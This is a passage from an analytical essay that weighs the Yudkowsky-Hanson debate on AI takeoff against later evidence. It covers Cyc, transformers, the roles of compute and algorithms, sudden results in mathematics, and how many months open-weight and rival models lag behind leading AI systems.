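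Three of Yudkowsky's reasons were historical: humans overtook chimpanzees completely, chimpanzees can't work as scientists, and the invention of science sped up many different fields. Hanson thought humans overtook chimpanzees because of culture. He thought chimpanzees could do some useful jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, but people have domesticated very few species. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up skills as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother, but never became anything like a scientist. That seems a good answer, since Kanzi was willing to learn. Hanson has the better argument about science, which he thinks people had tried before in groups too small to sustain it. Science needed more people and more communication, and it developed without a change in human brains.

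Two of Hanson's own reasons were also historical: the record of small improvements and the slow growth of the early human population. He inferred from this slow growth that any change in human brains mainly helped innovations to spread.

Hanson's remaining reasons were about AI research. Yudkowsky observed that people trying to build general AI worked on architecture and shared little content. Hanson said that they were a small minority and that most AI researchers collected small insights. He said universities discouraged the large team projects needed to combine a lot of content, because small changes to a big system are hard to publish. He also said that older researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. His last reason was a lesson the computer scientist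 Douglas Lenat drew from his own work.

### Cyc

In the early 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding better rules. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down what people know.

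Cyc's staff enter facts by hand in a logical language. To record that Bob works as an engineer, for example, they link a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineers by a relation meaning "works as". An inference engine then combines such statements into chains of proof. Lenat planned to keep going until the system had enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Cyc now holds about 25 million such statements, according to the company behind it.

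Hanson admired Cyc in 2008 because its developers took content seriously. He expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, and he wrote in a comment that programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to use ordinary human writing.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, because its moves don't depend on the names of the pieces. Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but nothing would connect its symbols to the real world. Hanson objected that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation. His objection shows that the test is unfair to systems that work through language, but not that Cyc understood anything.

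By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. There is now much stronger evidence against his view, because programs have learned to use ordinary writing without help from Cyc and do far more than Cyc ever did.

### What large neural networks showed

Those programs are large language models. A developer takes a general-purpose neural network, usually a transformer (a design that Google researchers published in 2017), and trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The network learns grammar, geography and programming because they help it predict, without anyone writing a module for each.

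This is a serious problem for Hanson's picture of a project that has to build better versions of thousands of modules. A general training method produces the parts together, so a project that improves the method, or does more training with it, improves many skills at once. A finished model may still have many parts, as Hanson would expect, but people don't have to invent them one at a time. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the independent writer Gwern recalled in 2022 that years of papers had included many contraptions of a dozen components that achieved a small gain and were never heard of again.

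Yudkowsky's brilliant small team did not do any better. Gwern attributes the progress almost entirely to hardware and to making better use of it. He was once keen on using computers to search for better network designs, but decided that researchers would have done better to spend the same computing power on a larger standard model. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. But the developers who made progress needed data centres and a large share of everything people had written. So Hanson was right that a capable AI would have to inherit most of its knowledge from civilisation, though wrong about how it would do so.

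Deep insights may still remain to be found. In a later discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the dependence on computing power to the limits of researchers' own minds rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That is hard to test, but children learn to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on, so there must be some more efficient way to learn. A team that found one and kept it secret could do much more than its rivals with the same computers. Hanson doubts anyone will get that kind of advantage.

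### Scoring the predictions

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) tried to work out whether Yudkowsky or Hanson had predicted better, judging by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. 1a3orn used only the book of their debate, which made it harder to pick favourable quotations, and looked mainly for predictions that the book supported in several places and that later events had tested.

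Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and on whether AI would come before brain emulation. The emulation result counted for little, because Hanson had thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first and both men had been very unsure about dates. Hanson did better on computing power and on two closely related questions about sharing between AI systems. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though weighting the predictions differently could produce a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

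Some figures in the discussion below the post support the verdict on computing power. By these figures, the amount used in a training run grew more than ten-thousandfold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a fixed result by a factor of 44. That is at least 13 doublings from computing power and between five and six from algorithms. One commenter objected that the figure of 44 reflects a specific improvement on one measure and overstates how much algorithms have improved in general.

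One of them asked which would have helped researchers in 2008 more, a shipment of modern chips or the 2017 paper on transformers. 1a3orn admitted to preferring the paper. Ideas therefore mattered more than a simple verdict for computing power would suggest, but those researchers would still have needed to build a supercomputer to make good use of the paper.

A score of three to two is weak evidence. Two of the five questions are nearly the same, one person chose and judged them all, and 1a3orn admitted to skim-reading parts of the book that seemed irrelevant. The most important question here, whether one simple design can learn many different skills, is not among the five. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for general designs in the debate, pointing out that people design cars without having a special brain area for it, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out even more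 general than he had claimed. 1a3orn searched the book for words such as "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The book does predict that AI able to replace people at work like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but not that its design would be simple.

1a3orn also declined to say who was right about the importance of human knowledge. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games and played better than the versions that had. But a program can easily get perfect feedback in Go. For StarCraft, a more complicated game with hidden information, DeepMind had to train its program on human games first. Language models depend much more heavily on human work, and the report on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, lists 18 authors for data, more than for architecture.

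One commenter's summary seems fairer than the score. He thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on very general architectures, and Hanson had one on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

### Separate services or one system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different future made of many parts, in which advanced AI is a collection of services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to make long-term plans, however good it gets. Creating new services is also a task, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything, although no single system in it can. AI research could speed up enormously in such a world without any system rewriting itself.

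Hanson welcomed this view as similar to his own, but in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he distinguished two kinds of lumpiness. His argument concerns the size of innovations, and Drexler's concerns how many tasks one system performs. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, thousands of small improvements could go into one system that does everything, while a single great discovery could improve a thousand separate services.

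Rohin Shah accepted that services would probably come first but doubted that they would last. In a summary of Drexler's report (2019), he argued that deep learning usually works best end to end, with one network trained on a whole job instead of the job being divided into human-designed parts. Vision and language had already moved to end-to-end training, and he thought robotics was doing the same. He therefore expected a single general system, once someone could build it, to outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

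Ngo made a similar case in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), arguing that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes. He also argued that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them. Ngo didn't rule out a capable AI having parts, but he argued that the parts wouldn't be competitive if people had to choose, or even understand, what each one does.

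Hanson replied that Drexler's critics were making the same old mistake as Marx, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and people new to software, who overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much structure. He granted that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the ones they replaced. But he wrote that even the best of them had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

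Shah and Ngo were largely right about where ability would come from. As of 2026, the same model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. Training a large model costs too much to repeat for every task, so developers train one on general material and adapt it cheaply. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models weakened his argument that general systems would be harder to build.

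Hanson did better at predicting how people would use AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent essay, Drexler writes that systems of many components are now dominant and that organising them has become central. Developers now run teams of agents in which one plans the work, others do parts of it and others check it. This also supports Hanson's prediction that larger systems would need more structure. In *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes Drexler's picture as an ecology.

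The agents in such a team, however, are often copies of one model with different instructions. If separate firms had built a thousand different services, a project would have to improve or buy each of them to get far ahead. When the planner, the programmer and the checker all run on the same model, a developer that improves the model improves all three at once. To argue against a local takeoff, Hanson then has to rely on how much an improved model costs, how large each improvement is and how soon other developers can match it, because he can no longer say that intelligence has too many parts for one project to improve.

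## Whether deep learning advanced by a few large steps

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has produced most AI progress since 2012, so its history is the best evidence on how large a single improvement in AI can be. People who think this progress was lumpy usually point to five advances: AlexNet (2012), AlphaGo Zero and the transformer (both 2017), GPT-3 (2020) and the first reasoning models (2024).

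### AlphaGo Zero and the weight of one surprise

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned partly from records of human games. It used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. A search procedure looked ahead from the network's suggestions and found better moves. Training then taught the network to suggest those moves directly. DeepMind took the search procedure and the network's general design from earlier work.

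Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. On his reading of Hanson, the need for accumulated human knowledge should have held back rapid gains, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result. He added that building it had not required parts from a large market of specialised companies. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself.

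Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had many of these, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which also beat humans at narrow tasks. Large software systems combine many such tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that any single new tool would be the last one needed. A takeoff would require one system to beat the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and Go is only one game. A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than an additional tool because it replaced many hand-made parts of earlier Go programs. Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson's view, said he would change his mind if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex. Large language models have since partly met that test.

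AlphaGo Zero was also a smaller advance in playing strength than its fame suggests. On DeepMind's rating scale, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo scored about 3,100, the version that beat Lee 3,700, the early 2017 version 4,900, and AlphaGo Zero 5,200, so the last step was the smallest. The famous three days of training included 4.9 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish fewer than 200,000.

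Whether one surprise should change anyone's mind depends on how much data the existing estimate is based on. Hanson said it should not, comparing it to a single earthquake. If ten large earthquakes struck in the past century and another strikes next year, the estimated rate rises by 9 percent. If the record covers only the past decade and contains one earthquake, another next year raises the estimate by 82 percent. In 2017, deep learning had been prominent for only about five years. Hanson's comparison therefore works only if AI research is similar enough to other research for that longer record to apply, and Yudkowsky denies that it is.

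A simple Bayesian comparison shows how much the number of surprises matters. An event supports one view over another only if the first view made it more likely, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had himself lost money betting against the speed of progress in Go. Suppose his view implies four surprises as large as AlphaGo Zero per decade, and Hanson's implies one. These rates are made up, and the calculation assumes that surprises arrive independently. After k surprises in T years, the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view change by a factor of

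4^k · e^(−0.3T)

Each surprise multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by four, and each passing year cuts them by about a quarter. One surprise in the five years to 2017 gives a factor of 0.9, so opinions should barely move. Two would give 3.6 and three would give 14, which supports Hanson's remark that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Over the 12 years from AlexNet to the first reasoning models, five surprises would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 28, but a single one would favour Hanson by a factor of nine. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of the five advances count as surprises.

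### The other four advances

AlexNet was an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto. It used a convolutional network, a design that had been used to read handwritten digits since 1989. Its makers built a much larger version, trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and did the computing on graphics cards made for video games. The best error rate in the annual ImageNet contest had fallen from about 28 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2011. AlexNet cut it to about 15 percent, which was more than four years of progress at the previous pace, though that pace is based on only two contests. Small refinements mattered as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy applied modern training techniques to the 1989 network and cut its errors by 60 percent without making it larger.

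Before the transformer, the usual language networks were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer lets each word draw directly on other words in the passage, through a mechanism called attention, and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Researchers had been adding attention to older networks since 2014, but the transformer was new in dropping the word-by-word reading. Estimates of the gain differ widely. Ho and colleagues inferred from published results that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7, with a plausible range from 3 to 46. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of both kinds and extrapolated to a factor of about 77 for the training budgets of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023.

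With GPT-3, the large step was mostly in size. It had much the same design as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times bigger, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI's researchers had recently published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as developers make it larger and train it on more text. A later version from DeepMind has the form

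error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Nothing in this curve jumps. Gwern recalls that many researchers dismissed GPT-3 at first as a disappointing return on a colossal expense. Half a year later, some of them were calling it an obvious extrapolation. DeepMind's formula, published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, also showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used.

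Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Researchers already knew that asking a language model for such steps improved its answers. For o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, to make the model better at producing these steps. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

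Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Advances in language models can therefore be compared by converting the compute each one saved into months of ordinary progress.

| Advance | Compute saving | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Ho and colleagues) | 7.2 times | 23 months |
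| Transformer at 2017 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 77 times | 50 months |
| Transformer at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 times | 68 months |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 times | 15 months |
| Reasoning models (cited by Gundlach and colleagues) | 10 times | 27 months |

None of these would reach the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to count an advance as a jump. Measuring in years of progress somewhat understates the transformer's contribution, because the transformer helped make the trend so fast. Five years of ordinary progress is also a lot in a field where models become outdated within months.

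Hanson assessed the large models in *Foom Update*, when they were more impressive as demonstrations than as products. He granted that architecture substantially affected their performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. But the models had done essentially no self-improvement, and their goals were simple and separate from the rest of the system, so he saw little support for the fear that an AI would rewrite itself and change its values. He also observed that the best models were not much better than the second and third best.

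The remark about self-improvement is out of date, because AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Hanson's observation about the best models is more relevant to a local takeoff, because even a very large advance can leave the leading developers close together if they all adopt it.

### Computing power and better algorithms

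A small project with one clever idea would struggle to match progress that comes from buying more chips, so it matters how much of deep learning's progress came from compute. Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. That is about 14 doublings from algorithms and about 20 from compute.

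They also estimated each factor's contribution by calculating how much it would reduce a model's error when the factors were added in every possible order, then averaging the results. By this method, larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. But developers usually introduced new methods and larger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Also, no pair of models in the data directly shows a 22,000-fold saving.

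Compute also accounts for a large share of progress in more recent figures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has grown two- to sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 47 to 70 percent of the combined growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which compute accounted for 56 percent of the reduction in working time as models improved. The other 44 percent is a residual that includes people getting better at using the models.

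The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms made a given level of performance about three times cheaper to run each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress in training, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Algorithms contribute less than compute at the low end of that range and far more at the high end. The high estimates would weaken the case that progress depends mainly on spending, but a fast rate could still come from many small changes.

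### Two changes that mattered more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular changes. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The effects also overlapped. The separate estimates, including one for the switch from LSTMs, multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

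Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers and LSTMs at different sizes. The smaller changes helped about as much at every size tested, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of it came from the transformer and another 16 percent from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text.

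This is the best evidence that the causes of AI progress were lumpy. Even if many small improvements supplied all of the gain missing from the reconstruction, the two changes would still account for about 72 percent of the 22,000-fold total. The extrapolation is a bigger worry, since none of the test networks had more than 29 million adjustable values. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and with similar effort they might have made large LSTMs work better. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops before reasoning models. The transformer combined several earlier ideas, so whether it counts as one step depends partly on how steps are defined.

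Because the gains depend on scale, the finding gives less support to the idea of a takeoff from a small project. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer's advantage somewhat more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. All the changes they studied together gave about a 20-fold saving at a very small budget, compared with 3,360-fold at a budget roughly a million times larger. The transformer, the largest algorithmic step in the record, therefore mainly benefited developers who could already afford a great deal of compute. A tiny team that had invented it in secret would have gained little from it, and might not even have recognised its value, because a method that greatly improves large models can look modest in a small test.

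Scale also helps explain why Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with only about a fifth of algorithmic progress. Their formula assumes that the transformer reduces error by a fixed percentage, and treats the rest as a steady yearly trend. Since training budgets grew every year, a single invention that helps more at larger budgets would look in their data like a steady stream of new inventions.

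### Sudden results in mathematics

Steady progress can also produce sudden results, as it did in mathematics in 2026. Early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what leading models could do. By early December, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

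Steady improvement could cause such a wave. In a simple model, the difficulty of 100 imaginary open problems follows a bell curve, and an AI solves every problem below its own level of ability. If its ability is 2.5 standard deviations below the average difficulty, it solves fewer than one of the 100. If it then improves by two standard deviations, it solves 31, although an equal improvement just beforehand would have added almost none.

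Famous open problems in mathematics are probably more similar in difficulty than the tasks in most kinds of work, because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. An AI that gets slightly better than the best mathematicians can therefore solve many of them at once. Most occupations include both easy and hard tasks, so AI should take them over more gradually.

Part of the suddenness came from how people used the models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in one day. The model fully solved 63 percent of these and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions. But a success rate of about 9 percent became a historic event because OpenAI tried so many problems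 at once, in a field with a large backlog.

It is less clear that the models' underlying ability rose steadily. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of the length of software and research tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length has doubled every four to seven months, which suggests fast but fairly regular improvement. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI probably tried those problems because the model's scientific reasoning had jumped substantially. The most likely explanation is that the models improved somewhat unevenly and a threshold in mathematics made the effects look far more abrupt.

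The Bayesian comparison depends on whether causes or results are counted. If a surprise must be an algorithmic change as important as the transformer, there were one or two between 2012 and 2024, and the made-up rates favour Hanson by a factor of two to nine. If a surprise is instead a sudden gain in what AI could do, AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and o1 arguably all qualify, and four surprises favour Yudkowsky by a factor of seven. Counting causes is the fairer test of Hanson's argument, because that argument concerns the size of innovations. The count of results should matter more to people who want warning before AI becomes dangerous.

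A sudden result in mathematics is still far from power over the economy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, though he expected some of the ideas behind them to become useful eventually. Both OpenAI and Anthropic made major discoveries, so the advances weren't confined to one project.

Even so, a threshold can briefly turn a short lead into a large difference in results. If ability in the bell-curve model rises by two standard deviations in six months, a rival one month behind can solve 20 of the 100 problems when the leader can solve 31. A rival three months behind can solve only about 7. By the time the leader can solve 84, the rival one month behind can solve 75. The gap matters most if the leader can use what it gains near the threshold to improve faster before the rival reaches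 it.

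## How quickly rivals match an AI advance

An AI developer that makes a large advance stays ahead only until a rival matches it. To match it, a rival has to learn that the advance exists, work out how to reproduce it, and build a system that uses it.

### How knowledge gets out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he thought was the first systematic study of how fast technical information leaks between companies, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they knew within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail. Rivals can learn a product's details by buying it and taking it apart.

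*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of ideas by citations. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time needed to build on an idea and publish the result, so firms would have heard about the ideas sooner.

A year would be a very long lead in AI. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, so a developer one year behind would be limited to tasks between an eighth and a third as long as the leader's.

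AI developers seem to learn from each other faster than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes researchers gossiping, moving between companies and reconstructing methods from public information. Knowing that something can be done also helps a rival, because it can then assign staff to the problem with some confidence. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it by then. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, some using several times less compute.

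A rival that knows the method still has to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps working during that time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others evidently doesn't spare them much trial and error. When a smaller company publishes a good method, the largest companies can learn from it too, so the gap between them may stay the same.

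### Whether AI systems would be too different to share

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI projects to pick up much less from one another than ordinary companies do. He thought the designs presented at AI conferences were so different that just giving two of them a common language for facts would take immense work. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint his example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds other ideas on it, so their thoughts end up in different languages, even if the same programmers built both systems on the same design. He thought AIs would have to become very sophisticated before translating between them got easier. He also expected that as computing got cheaper, it would become simpler to share raw data and let each system learn for itself.

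He expected improvements to an AI's code to stay within the project that made them for the same reason. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change for use in a system written differently. Major insights might be worth selling, but only a few algorithms had ever spread widely through the field. If improvements stay within a project, the further improvements they make possible stay there too.

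Hanson replied three days later that nearly every new technology starts out in many styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, popular designs become harder to displace. He thought AI designs were still diverse because visionaries and academics had little reason to make their systems compatible, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards. If AI developers with real customers followed common standards and improved their systems mostly by accumulating shared content, he thought the industry might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

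In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner on exchanging content and said his position on exchanging improvements looked entirely correct. AI designs converged, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, text and images. Developers routinely take a network somebody else trained and adapt it to a new task, and adapting a language model to handle pictures isn't enormously difficult. Some image generators are similar enough that people can average the numbers inside two of them and get a working generator.

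Several commenters disagreed about content. One thought that averaging models worked only for image generators, and that two language models could not learn from each other by exchanging anything internal. People do average language models too, but usually ones that started as copies of the same model. Another commenter pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and discard the old ones, as Yudkowsky's view would predict.

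Yudkowsky deserves more credit on content than he gets in the verdict, because developers do share data and repeat the learning, much as he described. Hanson also gave one bad reason for his prediction. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design, and large language models have come much closer to that than he thought possible.

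Hanson's prediction about methods matters more to a local takeoff, and it was right. A developer that learns a rival's method can use it, because both train similar networks on similar chips. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to keep improvements inside one project even if nobody tried to hide them. Designs are now mostly compatible, so a leader that wants to stop rivals from using its methods has to keep them secret.

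### Measured catch-up times

Most of the dates and scores for how long rivals have taken come from two comparisons. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and compares the models in each period on tests suited to that period. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a single index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Both concentrate on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In the table, every matching model except Jurassic-1 and Gemini Ultra is open-weight.

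| Model to match | Released | Matched by | Lag | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 14 months | AI21's own tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Meta's own tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 months | Average of four tests (Cloutier and colleagues) |
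| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 11 months | Google's own tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months | Nearly equal average on four tests (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Reasoning tests (Cloutier and colleagues) |
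| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Tests of work as an agent (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | Tests of work as an agent (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) |

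The measured lag can change by many months depending on the test. DeepSeek took a little over four months to match o1-preview by one measure and twice as long by another. The results for Llama 3.1 405B varied even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 71 days behind when Meta released it. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, it had overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 17 months old, but still scored well below GPT-4o.

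Part of the discrepancy comes from how people measure the lag. Raschka measures back from an open-weight model's release to the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Because the best closed score rises in steps, the lag for a model slightly better than the old leader is counted from the new leader's release, even if the new leader is much better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, between GPT-5 at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, but Kimi K2.6's score was closer to that of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

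Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each new period, from about 17 months to 8.5 and then 4.8. Three numbers are weak evidence for a trend, and the last depends on which model starts the period. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests. If the period started with GPT-5.2 instead, the last figure would be six months, and the lag would not have halved again.

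### The gap in late 2026

Other estimates don't show the lag steadily narrowing. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

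Lags are longer in some specialised areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on his computer security tests, scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. The UK government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

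Open-weight models can be catching up on one index without catching up across many tests. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the lags on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days on a related index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind at its release 29 days earlier, and no better open-weight model had come out since. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives the lowest figure.

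The leader's closest rivals are usually other developers of closed models. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about three points of one another, less than half the average gap between closed and open-weight models. Their margins of error overlapped, so the order could have been different. With scores this close, a single release can change which of the three leads. In late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected users had access to it. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

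This is good evidence that no developer yet has methods the others can't match. It's weaker evidence about how long a really new advance would stay with one company, since all three may have been improving on methods they already shared.

### Why the gap can look smaller than it is

Tests become much less useful for comparing models once the models do well on them. If a leader answers 97 percent of the questions and a rival 95 percent, the two look almost equal, though harder questions might separate them widely. Cloutier and colleagues therefore changed their tests from one period to the next. They describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of ability, then the others work out what it did and catch up. When their reasoning period began, the tests used to define the previous period were too easy to show everything o1 could do. An index made of older tests could show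 a small gap just after a new ability had opened a large one.

Developers can also train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its scores faster than its usefulness. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic builds around its models, and largely to the difference between tests and real work.

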